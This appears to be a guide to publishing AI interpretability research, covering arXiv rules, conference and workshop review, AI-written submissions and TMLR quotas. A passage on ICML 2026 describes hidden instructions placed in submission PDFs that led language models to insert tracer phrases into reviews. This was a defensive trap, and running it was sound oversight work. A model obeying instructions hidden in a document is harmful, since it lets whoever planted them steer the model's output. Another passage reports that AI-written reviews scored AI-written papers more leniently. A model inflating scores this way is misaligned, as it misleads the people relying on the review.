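Independent tests of the line-break result took longer. In November 2026, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reported a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, so the shape is not unique to Claude. The fit was far from perfect. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation in the model's average activations, and 73% after the researchers trained the model on the task.

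The introspection result has changed more as other researchers have tested it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the test on open models and concluded that a model can detect an injected thought without access to what the thought is about, which is a weaker ability than the one Lindsey described. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found that models detected injections across many different prompts and raised no false alarms, but the study is not independent because Lindsey and Ameisen co-wrote it.

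### What an author without a famous lab can copy

Much of the format is free to use. Distill's template is open source, and its editors pointed to the researcher David Ha, who used it to publish articles cheaply on one-off websites. They thought such sites also suited authors from several institutions, who might not want their joint work to appear on one partner's blog. Anyone can release code, list who did what, mark a result as preliminary and upload a permanent copy to arXiv. An author can also ask a likely critic for a comment and print it in full.

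People to build the figures and experts to review the draft are harder to find. Anthropic had two people to build the workspace article's interactive figures, and it could get one of the world's best-known neuroscientists to read a draft. A doctoral student who writes to 23 experts may get no replies. A well-designed website also won't impress a hiring committee that counts only formal publications. Even Distill, a peer-reviewed journal, could not persuade such institutions to count its articles.

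An outsider can still do well by following up a lab's result on a model that anyone can use. In late 2025 the blogger vgel followed up Lindsey's experiment in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, using an open model with 32 billion parameters that at first seemed unable to detect injected thoughts. Its written answers showed no sign of detection, but the probabilities it assigned to possible answers shifted slightly when a thought was present, and better prompts made the effect much stronger. vgel published this on a personal website, without the backing of a lab or journal, and a later paper that reinterpreted Lindsey's result cited it.

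## arXiv preprints

Suppose an independent researcher like vgel has tested a published interpretability method on an open model and wants to post the result on arXiv. Submission is free, and an experienced author can do it in 15 minutes. A first paper can take much longer, because arXiv has tightened its rules repeatedly since October 2025, mainly to deal with the large number of AI-generated submissions.

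### Finding an endorser

The author first registers an account. Until January 21, 2026, newcomers with an email address from a university or research institute could usually submit without an endorsement. Now they need one too, unless they have posted in the same section before. According to Library Learning Space, Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish.

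An institutional email address still helps a little. According to arXiv's page *Math Endorsement*, an account in mathematics may be endorsed automatically if its owner has an institutional address and has claimed ownership of a paper that a co-author submitted. If arXiv applies the same test in computer science, an unaffiliated researcher who has co-written a paper will still need an endorser for the first one they submit alone.

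The submission system gives the newcomer a six-character code to send to a possible endorser. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the area, and arXiv counts only those submitted between three months and five years ago. A link at the bottom of every abstract page shows which of the paper's authors qualify, so the newcomer could start with the people who invented the method. arXiv asks newcomers not to email large numbers of endorsers at once.

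An endorser has to check that the work suits the subject area and that its author knows the basics of the field, but not that the work is correct. Some endorsers ask for more. One established author wants to see the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review before agreeing. Endorsers have some reason to be careful, since arXiv can take away their right to endorse.

All this is harder for people who don't know anyone in the field than for a doctoral student, who can ask a supervisor. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher argued that the system puts outsiders at a structural disadvantage. The researcher also wrote that they disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and that arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". This is only the researcher's account, but it suggests that an author shouldn't count on arXiv's staff to waive the rule. The simplest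 solution is to find a collaborator who can already submit, because any of a paper's authors can upload it.

### Files and subject category

Most machine-learning researchers write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system that turns a plain text file into a formatted document. arXiv requires the LaTeX source for these papers. *Submission Guidelines* rules out PDFs made from LaTeX, though arXiv accepts PDFs made with a word processor. arXiv's software finds the main file, compiles the paper and shows the author a preview. Compilation often fails because of small mistakes, such as a figure called Figure1.PDF that the text refers to as figure1.pdf.

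arXiv doesn't accept links in place of figures, so authors must include every figure in the paper as a still image. They must also grant arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute the paper. Since February 2026, as Feder reported in *Physics Today*, they must write in English or supply a full English translation.

The author must then choose a subject category. A technical interpretability paper normally belongs in cs.LG (machine learning) or cs.CL (computation and language). Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who has posted a lot of safety work on arXiv, warned forum users in 2022 against listing such papers only under cs.AI, the general category for artificial intelligence. He suggested cs.CY (computers and society) for conceptual and philosophical pieces.

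This choice affects how long a paper takes to appear. In July 2026, an author whose own submission had stalled counted the working days between submission and announcement for 63,847 papers from 2015 to 2026.

| Category | Papers in sample | Median delay | Mean delay | A tenth of papers took at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cs.LG | 803 | 1 day | 1.7 days | 2 days |
| cs.CL | 481 | 1 day | 2.3 days | 2 days |
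| cs.AI | 7,290 | 1 day | 2.0 days | 2 days |
| cs.CY | 1,764 | 2 days | 6.0 days | 21 days |

Technical papers usually come out the next working day. In cs.CL, the mean delay is higher than the 90th percentile, so a few papers must have waited a very long time. Moderators can move a paper to a different category, and the analyst suspected that cs.CY is slow partly because it receives many papers first submitted to other categories. Submissions rose without a sustained increase in delays. The sample includes only papers that arXiv eventually announced, though, and authors whose papers it rejected may have waited longer.

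### What moderators judge

Before arXiv announces a paper, the submission goes through "a series of automated and human checks" (*Submission Status*). During this time, an author who spots a mistake can withdraw the submission, fix it and submit again, but the paper's place in the queue then depends on the later submission time.

The human moderators are volunteers with the highest degree in their field. They check whether a paper is complete, properly presented and in the right category. They can also reject it for plagiarism, or because they think it lacks originality or significance. arXiv asks for "refereeable" contributions, meaning work that a referee could assess, but does not require anyone to assess it. If our author left out a random baseline and drew the wrong conclusion from a probe, this process is not designed to catch the mistake.

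Moderators are much stricter about the kind of document they accept. arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* lists work that arXiv typically refuses, and much of it is welcome on the Alignment Forum, including research proposals, opinion pieces, course projects and "very short work". Google DeepMind's June 2026 post on Gemini's safety training would probably have been too short. The list also includes undergraduate research, but not negative results or replications, so a full-length replication is an acceptable kind of paper even if its results are negative.

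According to arXiv's support page *Why is my submission on Hold?*, authors can get in touch if their paper is still on hold after 48 hours, but staff can't give regular updates. Moderators don't give feedback on papers they decline. Authors may appeal, though arXiv sometimes wants a conventional journal to accept the paper first. It doesn't explain its decisions on appeals.

Authors can replace an announced paper with a corrected version, but at most once a week after the fifth version. arXiv has no comment section, but it accepts short papers that comment on another arXiv paper, even if they could not stand alone. The original authors may reply in the same way. Each critic may post only one comment per paper and must add anything further in a new version of that comment. This is clumsier than a LessWrong thread, but it lets a reader who finds a serious flaw post the objection on the same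 server as the paper.

### Reviews and position papers

Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has considered review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers (arguments for a view) only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted them. arXiv announced this practice in *Attention Authors*. It doesn't affect ordinary research papers. The Decoder reported that, according to arXiv, this isn't technically a new rule, because neither kind was ever on its official list of accepted paper types and moderators had admitted them at their discretion. arXiv may do the same in other fields if they receive too many AI-generated reviews.

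The rule would have delayed one of the best-known papers in the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). In what they called a "forward-facing review", 29 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and elsewhere set out what the field still couldn't do and what it should work on next. For example, they pointed out that the methods for splitting a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations.

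"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" appeared on arXiv in January 2025 and in the journal TMLR that September. Today its authors would have to wait for the journal's decision before submitting it to arXiv, so it could appear there as much as eight months later. The delay matters more for a list of research priorities than for a history of the subject, because another group might spend those months on a problem it would have avoided after reading the list. The authors could still post the paper on a forum or a company website in the meantime. Most of them work at institutions that people already follow, so it would find readers.

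An unknown author with a good survey has more to lose from the rule. Stanford Libraries responded to it by offering Stanford's computer scientists its own repository, which gives each document a DOI, a permanent identifier that others can cite. People without a university can use open repositories such as Zenodo, which hosts the open letter about endorsements. These repositories make a survey citable, but they don't put it in the daily listings that machine-learning researchers read.

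arXiv refuses to look at any survey until someone else has reviewed it, even if a moderator could recognise it at a glance as serious work. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since a language model can produce a passable survey of any topic in minutes, and a volunteer would need far longer to work out whether it was any good.

### AI output and the monthly limit

arXiv allows authors to use AI tools. They must report any significant use, they can't name a model as an author, and everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who don't check what a model has written. As 404 Media reported, they face a one-year ban, and afterwards a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will take them.

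The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover model-generated note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. A moderator must document the problem and the section chair must confirm it, according to comments by Dietterich that techyes reproduced. Authors can appeal.

Two months later Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a slightly milder system to the physics magazine CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year is up. arXiv requires peer-reviewed papers from only some of them, depending on what they did, and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, so a collaborator's bibliography is worth checking as well as your own.

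Specialists in research integrity had mixed views. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, Anna Abalkina welcomed the ban as a measure against paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers. But the ban is narrow. If an author lets a model label hundreds of features and never checks the labels, the paper may be worthless but contain nothing that arXiv would count as incontrovertible evidence.

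The most recent change, in force since October 1, 2026, limits every author to two new papers per calendar month and three in progress at a time. Rejected papers count towards the two, as Avasthi (2026) points out in a critical blog post. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. arXiv also complained about "salami papers", which 闻乐 (2026) explains on the Chinese technology site QbitAI as single studies split into several papers.

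Co-authors may be able to avoid the limit by taking turns to submit. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to do this, because he understands the limit as applying only to the person who submits a paper. arXiv's moderation rules refer to "each author", which leaves some doubt. Submissions rose again in October, the limit's first month, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), though nobody knows how many there would have been without the limit.

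Avasthi mainly objects that the supply of volunteer moderators now determines how much science enters the scientific record. AI tools can help a researcher answer a question in days, and Avasthi sees no reason why honest work done at that speed should have to wait. This is a fair complaint for a team as prolific as Google DeepMind's. Most individuals don't finish two papers a month, so they are more likely to run into the limit because arXiv has rejected a submission.

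### Should forum posts go on arXiv?

In August 2022, a LessWrong post argued that many of the site's research posts should also be on arXiv. According to the post, more people would find them there, since Google Scholar and various newsletters pick up arXiv papers. Citations would accumulate publicly and encourage others to read the work. The post also argued that arXiv would protect researchers' credit for their ideas. Otherwise, someone could add a little to an idea from a forum post and claim the whole thing, because academics might not count the post as a publication.

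One commenter, who had been paid to summarise evidence for governments and companies, said that such summaries almost always left out anything missing from Google Scholar and similar databases. Another doubted that arXiv offered much except status, arguing that people who search for an AI safety topic already find LessWrong and that a web page is easier to search and browse than a PDF. People who use AI safety terms may well find LessWrong, but an academic who studies the same question under another name would not necessarily search for those terms.

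The original post estimated that submission would take less than an hour if everything went well. Hendrycks agreed that the best posts should go on arXiv but set a much higher bar. His rule of thumb was that a post that took less than 300 hours of work probably shouldn't go there. arXiv's moderators had warned some professors that they would probably reject papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project, and Hendrycks thought that most people's first research project would fall short. He said that alignment researchers who submitted such work anyway would annoy the moderators and make things harder for one another.

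David Manheim, who had already turned several forum posts into papers, gave figures for one conversion that took several times as long as writing the post. The paper was about why people do theoretical research on AI agents. Issa Rice wrote the original post, probably in less than 20 hours, and logged 89 hours converting it. Manheim estimated spending another 20 to 60 hours as co-author, and put the total at close to 150.

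Manheim thought that much of this time had improved the paper, especially the extra writing, figures and citations, but that adopting a more scholarly style and struggling with LaTeX's margins and drawing commands had not. Another of Manheim's examples, a paper on Goodhart's law (the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it), began as a post that had taken well under 300 hours of specific work. On a strict reading, Hendrycks's rule would have kept that post off arXiv, but other researchers later cited the paper more than 50 times.

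All these figures date from three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A language model can now convert a post to LaTeX and redraw its diagrams in minutes, so the least useful part of those 150 hours has almost disappeared. A model can also draft the extra text and suggest citations, but the author has to check them, and under the 2026 rules could lose access to arXiv for a year over an invented reference. The 300-hour rule is also less useful now, because when a model can write the code and run the experiments, the hours a person spends are a weaker sign of whether the result is good.

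### The grokking paper

The test case in the 2022 debate was a post by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum on grokking. A network groks when it first memorises its training examples and then, after a long period with little visible progress, learns to handle examples it has never seen. To find out what such a network had learned, Nanda and Lieberum trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

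A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network had found a method based on Fourier transforms, which amounts to turning each number into an angle. If the count starts again at p, the network takes a frequency w, a whole-number multiple of 2π/p, and represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb. It can then combine them using a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

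Adding p to a number rotates the angle by one or more full circles and leaves the cosine unchanged, so the network doesn't need to subtract anything. Sharkey and colleagues later used this result as an example of how differently networks and people can solve the same problem.

Nanda's post described a complete mechanism backed by experiments, and it was laid out much like a paper, with an introduction and a list of contributions. Nanda printed the post to a PDF and uploaded it, and arXiv rejected it. Hendrycks blamed the formatting, and said that Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, seemed to have liked the content. Nanda was already paying someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, but arXiv rejected that version too, without giving a reason.

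Nanda gave up for the time being and counted the experience as evidence against the claim that putting posts on arXiv was easy, but still thought doing so might be worth the effort. A paper on the research appeared on arXiv in January 2023, and ICLR published it that year.

arXiv never explained what was wrong with the first two versions. Formatting was probably not the only problem, because the second version was in LaTeX. Tone may have contributed. Another forum author converted a series of posts on brain-like AI to a PDF, which arXiv rejected, and wondered whether the casual style and funny pictures were to blame. One commenter claimed that the moderators disliked independent researchers without a PhD, but Manheim had posted papers without an affiliation and never had trouble.

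The same two rejections would do the author more harm now. If both came in one month, they would use up the author's whole allowance, and arXiv warns people whose work it has declined to expect closer scrutiny next time. An unaffiliated author with a promising post should therefore rewrite it as a paper before first submitting it.

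## Peer-reviewed conferences and workshops

arXiv did not need a referee's report to post the grokking paper, but ICLR did. In machine learning, conferences do much of what journals do in other sciences, so an acceptance from ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML is the kind of formal publication that hiring committees count. Workshops at the same conferences use a lighter version of the process and give authors an answer in weeks.

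### From deadline to decision

A conference takes submissions to its main track once a year, by a fixed deadline. The steps after submission change little from year to year. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes these steps at NeurIPS 2021, where its four authors were programme chairs.

Authors remove their names and anything else that might identify them from the paper, then upload it to OpenReview, a website that many conferences use to manage reviewing. The organisers assign the paper to unpaid reviewers, who each give it an overall score and write a report. In 2021, 99.7% of papers had at least three reviews when authors first saw them. An area chair oversees the reviews for a batch of papers and is responsible for the quality of those reviews.

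The authors then had a week to reply. Replying can be the most useful part of the process for an interpretability researcher. If a reviewer points out that a probing experiment lacks a random baseline, the authors can run one and include the results in their reply. The reviewers then discuss the paper among themselves and may change their scores. The area chair recommends a decision, a senior area chair checks that different area chairs are applying similar standards, and the program chairs make the final decision. Most accepted authors present a poster. In 2021 the conference accepted 2,334 papers and chose 315 of them for talks or "spotlights".

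A good reply to reviewers doesn't always get a paper accepted. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion. Some area chairs also found serious problems that the reviewers had missed, so the conference rejected papers with high scores. The authors couldn't answer these late objections because another round of replies would have added weeks to the schedule.

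Authors also have little influence over who reviews their work. Conferences used to rely heavily on bidding, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to read. In 2025, NeurIPS relied less on bidding and more on OpenReview's automatic matching, to disrupt collusion rings, groups of researchers who arrange to review one another's papers favourably. The chairs think this probably made the reviews noisy in other ways. They also admitted that a new topic may not have enough experienced reviewers yet. Interpretability is growing fast enough for this to be a risk, so authors should define terms such as "sparse autoencoder" for a reviewer who has never used one.

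### Months for the main track, weeks for a workshop

ICML 2026 took place in Seoul from July 6 to 11. Some main-track papers had all their reviews by mid-March, and in May OptimAI Lab (2026), a research group, announced that the conference had accepted five of its papers. The wait is similar at NeurIPS, which set a deadline of May 6, 2026 for full papers and promised decisions on September 24, 20 weeks later. Authors present their work there in December. Papers for the next ICML are due by January 22, 2027, more than six months before the conference opens in Rio de Janeiro.

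The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026 in Seoul took submissions until May 8, announced decisions on June 12, and was held a month later, at the end of the conference. A researcher who got a result in April was far too late for the main track but could still present it at the workshop.

The workshop was non-archival, so authors could submit unfinished work or a paper they had also sent to NeurIPS. The two deadlines were two days apart, and an author who submitted to both could get comments at the workshop in July and the NeurIPS decision in September. The previous edition, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), accepted nine-page and four-page papers, and four pages is about right for a single experiment or a negative result.

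Workshops are faster than conferences, but authors give up formal publication. They also can't rely on a suitable workshop running again the next year, because organisers compete for places. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) report that they received 247 proposals and had room for 44. They made the selection themselves, without outside reviewers. They thought about 70 of the proposals would have made great workshops, and admitted that their final choices partly reflected personal taste.

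NeurIPS (2026) was about as selective, accepting 102 of 454 valid proposals for its December workshops. It suggested an August 29 deadline for workshop papers, so an author who missed the ICML workshops could try again less than two months later. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop ran at ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026.

### What the workshop's chairs found in 801 submissions

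The first edition of the workshop received 143 submissions, the second 320, and the third, seven months later, 801. ICML gave the workshop room for roughly 200 posters, so the workshop's chairs added a tier of virtual posters for papers that met their standard but did not fit in the hall. An author in this tier can list the acceptance on a CV but misses the conversations in front of the poster, which are a large part of the reason to go.

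The chairs, who are specialists in the subject, read hundreds of abstracts and often couldn't tell what one claimed even after three readings. They suspected that language models had written many of these papers. After the workshop, they tried to measure how many by running every submission and review from all three editions through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a model wrote a piece of text. Pangram scores a paper in chunks, and the chairs flagged every chunk above 0.75. A paper with 10 of its 40 chunks flagged would count as 25% AI-written.

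Papers written mostly by people did much better. Over 90% of spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their chunks flagged. The proportion of flagged text rose steadily from the best papers to the worst, and was highest among those the chairs rejected.

Part of this pattern comes from how the chairs selected papers. Before reviewing began, they used Pangram to flag suspicious abstracts and another program to flag references to papers that don't exist. One of the chairs then looked at every flagged paper. The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before any reviewer saw them (known as desk rejection), because the abstract was incomprehensible or the references contained egregious fabrications. A high Pangram score was one of only two ways to be flagged, so the desk-rejected papers were likely to have high scores.

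The results for papers that reached reviewers are better evidence, but they have two possible explanations. Papers full of machine-written text may describe worse research, or reviewers may dislike the style and mark it down. Pangram can't separate the two because it measures only how a text reads, not whether a model designed the experiment, ran it or made up the numbers. It would find nothing in a paper that a person wrote about research done entirely by an agent, but it would flag most of a paper if a researcher spent months on a careful experiment and then asked a model to write it up in better English.

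Pangram seems reliable as a measure of style. In a comparison of four detectors, it almost never misclassified human or model writing, even in very short passages. The chairs have a small conflict of interest, since Pangram's chief executive gave them free use of the program.

Solo papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The share of submissions from people who were first author on more than one rose from about 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Both kinds of paper contained more flagged text than average. This fits the obvious explanation that an agent can now do work that used to need collaborators, but it would also fit an influx of newcomers who don't know anyone in the field.

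Almost all the reviews from 2024 read as human-written. By 2026, half contained at least one chunk flagged as AI-written, and in 17% every chunk was flagged. About one review in six may therefore come from a language model, which matters to researchers who submit to a workshop mainly for expert comments.

AI-written reviews gave heavily AI-written papers an average recommendation of 3.82, compared with 3.08 from human reviews. The AI-written reviews might have happened to be of better papers, so the chairs also compared scores on each of the 24 heavily AI-written papers that had at least one review of each kind. On these papers, the AI-written reviews were an average of 1.38 points higher, a larger gap than before, and they also gave higher scores on all four of the more specific ratings.

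Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Reviewers who have a model write their reviews may also be more inclined to give generous scores to avoid an argument. The sample is also small. The result is still worrying, because AI-written papers and AI-written reviews are both becoming more common, and lenient reviews give weak papers a better chance of acceptance.

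The chairs suggested that workshops and conferences publish every submission, including rejected ones, with its authors' names after the decisions. ICLR already does this, even for withdrawn papers. The policy should discourage people from submitting papers they haven't read. It also makes submitting riskier for a doctoral student with an honest but half-finished result, who may prefer a venue that keeps rejections private.

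### Conference numbers and AI rules

The main tracks need reviewers for far more papers. ICML received 24,661 main-track submissions in 2026 and accepted 6,552, or 26.6% (ICML, 2026). NeurIPS received 21,575 in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, and accepted 5,290, or 24.5%. In *The Review Lottery*, a study of public review data, Huang (2026) counted 11,663 submissions to ICLR in 2025. From 2017 to 2025, ICLR accepted 31% of the submissions in Huang's data, which include papers that authors withdrew before a decision. A forum user called root gave an unofficial count of 19,797 submissions for 2026 in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*.

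Conferences can only handle this many submissions if authors review too. ICML asks authors to nominate a qualified "reciprocal reviewer" for each paper, and anyone who submits four or more papers must help with reviewing or organising. If reviewers neglect their duties, ICML can reject all the papers they submitted.

ICML 2026 also had two policies on reviewers' use of language models, which its chairs designed after surveying researchers twice in November 2025, according to ICML's *LLM Policy*. Policy A banned reviewers from using a model. Policy B allowed them to use one to understand the paper and related work, and to polish their own writing. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could insist on Policy A for their papers only if they were willing to follow it when they reviewed. The conference did not assign Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B.

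*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chairs then tested whether people had kept their word. Every submission's PDF contained an instruction, visible to a language model but not to a human reader, to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

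They caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews between them, about 1% of all reviews. A person checked each case, and the chairs calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of the offenders were those papers' reciprocal reviewers. Some already had a full set of reviews. The offenders' co-authors may have done nothing wrong, so anyone submitting to ICML has a strong interest in how their own co-authors review.

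The true number of violations must be higher, because the trap works only if a reviewer gives the whole PDF to a model and copies out the answer, and word of it spread early in the review period. The chairs also didn't judge the quality of the reviews. ICML's 1% can't fairly be compared with the workshop's 17%, because ICML looked for one careless way of breaking a promise, while the workshop's chairs counted text that sounded like a model's.

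Conferences also set rules for authors' conduct. ICLR announced that it would reject papers whose authors had used language models extensively without disclosing it. NeurIPS penalized negligence of any kind, and in 2025 it reversed its decisions on 11 papers because each had an author who had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

### Two committees for the same paper

Even careful reviewers disagree, and Beygelzimer and her fellow chairs measured how often. They duplicated a random tenth of the papers submitted to NeurIPS 2021. For each paper, they recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then randomly split them between the two copies. A different senior area chair handled each copy. The committees didn't know about the experiment. Submitting authors learned of it just before their reviews arrived and replied to each set separately.

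By then, 882 of these papers were still under review. One set of committees accepted 206 of them and the other accepted 195, but both accepted only 99. They disagreed about 203 papers, or 23.0%: 107 that only the first set accepted and 96 that only the second did.

This number means little without a baseline. Suppose that each committee had ignored the paper and accepted it with a probability of 22.7%, the average acceptance rate in the experiment. They would disagree whenever one said yes and the other no, which can happen in two ways:

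2 × 0.227 × (1 − 0.227) ≈ 0.351

Random committees would therefore disagree about 35.1% of papers. The real committees disagreed less often, but they were still closer to chance than to perfect agreement. Some of the disputes were over borderline papers. If a narrow acceptance and a narrow rejection don't count as a disagreement, the real committees' disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

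The two committees disagreed with about half (50.6%) of each other's acceptances but only 14.9% of each other's rejections. They agreed even less on which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a more selective conference would also be more arbitrary.

Reviewers do catch serious errors, but whether they catch a particular one can depend on who they are. The chairs had agreed to accept any paper that either committee recommended, unless somebody found a "fatal flaw". They rejected four papers for this reason, even though one committee had recommended each of them. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference published both papers after their authors met certain conditions.

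Carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement. In a survey the same year, authors typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance, but the actual rate was about 26%. When co-authors ranked their joint papers, they disagreed about which was better around a third of the time. Even people who know a paper as well as anyone can apparently disagree about its merits, so instructions for reviewers are unlikely to remove the problem.

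NeurIPS had run a smaller version of this experiment in 2014, in which two committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). The conference received more than five times as many papers in 2021, but there was no evidence that its decisions had become less consistent.

These are still the only two direct tests, and the newer one is five years old. Huang, an independent researcher, tried to estimate the same thing for ICLR without any duplicate reviews. The method treats the variation in scores as a mixture of real differences in quality between papers and noise from the reviewers. If reviewer noise has a variance of 1 and paper quality has a variance of σ², then quality accounts for this share of the total:

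ρ = σ² / (σ² + 1)

Huang's estimates of ρ, the share of variation explained by quality, ranged from 0.38 to 0.58 for the conferences from 2017 to 2025. In Huang's simulations, two committees judging the same paper disagreed about 20–25% of the time. There was no clear trend over the nine years.

Those figures are probably a little too favourable to reviewers. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the actual figure was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers. This is probably because ICLR's public scores date from after the reviewers had discussed the paper. If one reviewer persuaded another, the method treats their agreement as a sign of the paper's quality.

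*APRES* (2026) had pairs of language models make accept or reject decisions on the same papers, and found that they could be much more consistent than the NeurIPS committees, especially if both models came from the same family. This consistency doesn't show that the decisions are right, because two similar models can make the same mistake for the same reason. The workshop's reviews suggest that models may share a bias toward AI-written papers.

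For these reasons, a rejection is less informative than it feels to an author. If a reviewer identifies a missing control or a mistake in the analysis, that problem is worth fixing first. If the reviewers only found the result unexciting, other reviewers might disagree. Readers should be equally careful with acceptances, since conferences have accepted interpretability papers that contradict each other.

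### TMLR

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* was set up partly to make acceptance depend less on how exciting a paper is. According to the journal's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers should ask whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in its findings. They cannot reject a paper because its method isn't new or its results don't beat the previous best. If they are unsure whether anyone will be interested, they should assume someone will be.

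The first question suits interpretability, because authors can answer an objection by claiming less. For example, if an author claims that the model handles French using the neuron that is active on French text, a reviewer will rightly ask for a causal experiment. The author can run the experiment, or can claim only that the neuron's activity is correlated with French text. Conference reviewers might find the weaker claim too dull to accept.

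The second question still rules out some papers. A class report that reruns a published experiment without producing any general finding would probably fail, while a systematic study of whether a published method works in other settings could pass. TMLR has a special certification for replications that add new baselines or analysis, but it rejects papers that only repeat what others have already reproduced. The journal also warns that papers written entirely by current AI systems are unlikely to be clear and interesting enough.

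Authors can submit to TMLR at almost any time, although it closed for about five weeks over the 2025–26 holidays. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, each submission should get an action editor within a week. The editor acts as an area chair and can immediately reject a poor or unsuitable paper. Otherwise, the editor finds at least three reviewers and the paper appears anonymously on OpenReview. Authors can read each review as it comes in, but reviewers can't see one another's reviews until all are in. The reviewers then have at least two weeks to discuss the paper with the authors before making a final recommendation.

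The *2024 TMLR Annual Report*, by Cho, Kamath and colleagues, gives a median of 97 days from submission to decision, compared with 126 at NeurIPS that year. The journal accepted 69% of the papers that reached a decision, or 51% counting those that authors withdrew or editors rejected without review. Some authors wait much longer, but in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, zrobertson466920 examined 4,865 submissions and found that the rejection rate was about 28% however long the authors had waited.

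A rejected paper stays on OpenReview. Its authors remain anonymous unless they choose to reveal their names, in which case they can't submit a revised version later. Published papers are easier to correct than those at most conferences. Authors can request a change, and if the editors agree, they post a public notice and keep the earlier versions visible. The editors can also retract a paper whose findings turn out to be wrong, even if the mistake was honest.

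TMLR won't take expanded versions of conference papers or anything else that overlaps with an archival publication. Preprints and non-archival workshop papers are fine. A researcher could therefore present a paper at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in July, revise it in response to comments and submit it to TMLR in August. A paper in BlackboxNLP's published proceedings would not be eligible.

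Papers in the journal TMLR that earn certain certifications can now be presented at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, so publishing in a journal no longer has to mean missing the conference audience. NeurIPS (2026) chose 64 of these papers for its December meeting. One of them, "Many Circuits, One Mechanism", is about circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. Since November 2025, TMLR has also accepted papers as web pages with interactive figures. This gives authors much of what Distill offered, without relying on editors to help build the articles.

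### How TMLR's quota works

Single-author papers at TMLR increased 13-fold in a year, and the journal responded by limiting how much each person can submit. It uses a version of a proposal by Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) proposes a compromise between two ways of counting papers toward a limit. Counting each paper in full for every author would treat someone who writes alone the same as someone who contributes to a project with eight colleagues. Dividing each paper equally among its authors would let people get almost unlimited submissions by adding names.

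Each author starts the calendar year with a budget of 2. For a paper with *a* authors, each of them pays

cost(a) = 1 / (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/aᵖ)

Each paper counts toward an author's yearly limit of 2, and the number p controls how quickly the amount it counts for falls as authors are added. A solo paper counts as 1 whatever p is, so an author can submit two a year. TMLR also decided that someone who always writes in groups of nine should be able to submit nine papers a year, so each of those papers must count as 2/9, or about 0.22. That makes p about 0.539, which determines the amounts for other group sizes.

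| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers each author can submit in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 |

A researcher with a budget of 2 might submit a solo replication in February and two papers with two co-authors each later in the year. The replication uses 1.00 of the budget and the other two papers use about 0.45 each, or about 1.89 in total. The remaining 0.11 isn't enough for even a nine-author paper. If the researcher were also an active TMLR reviewer, the budget would be 4, which would leave enough for four more three-author papers.

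A paper counts against its authors' budgets even if an editor rejects it without review, so submitting one just to see what happens leaves less budget for other papers. Every author must also have enough budget left, so a student who hasn't used any can't submit a paper with a supervisor who has used all of theirs. This should happen less often than it would if every paper counted as 1.

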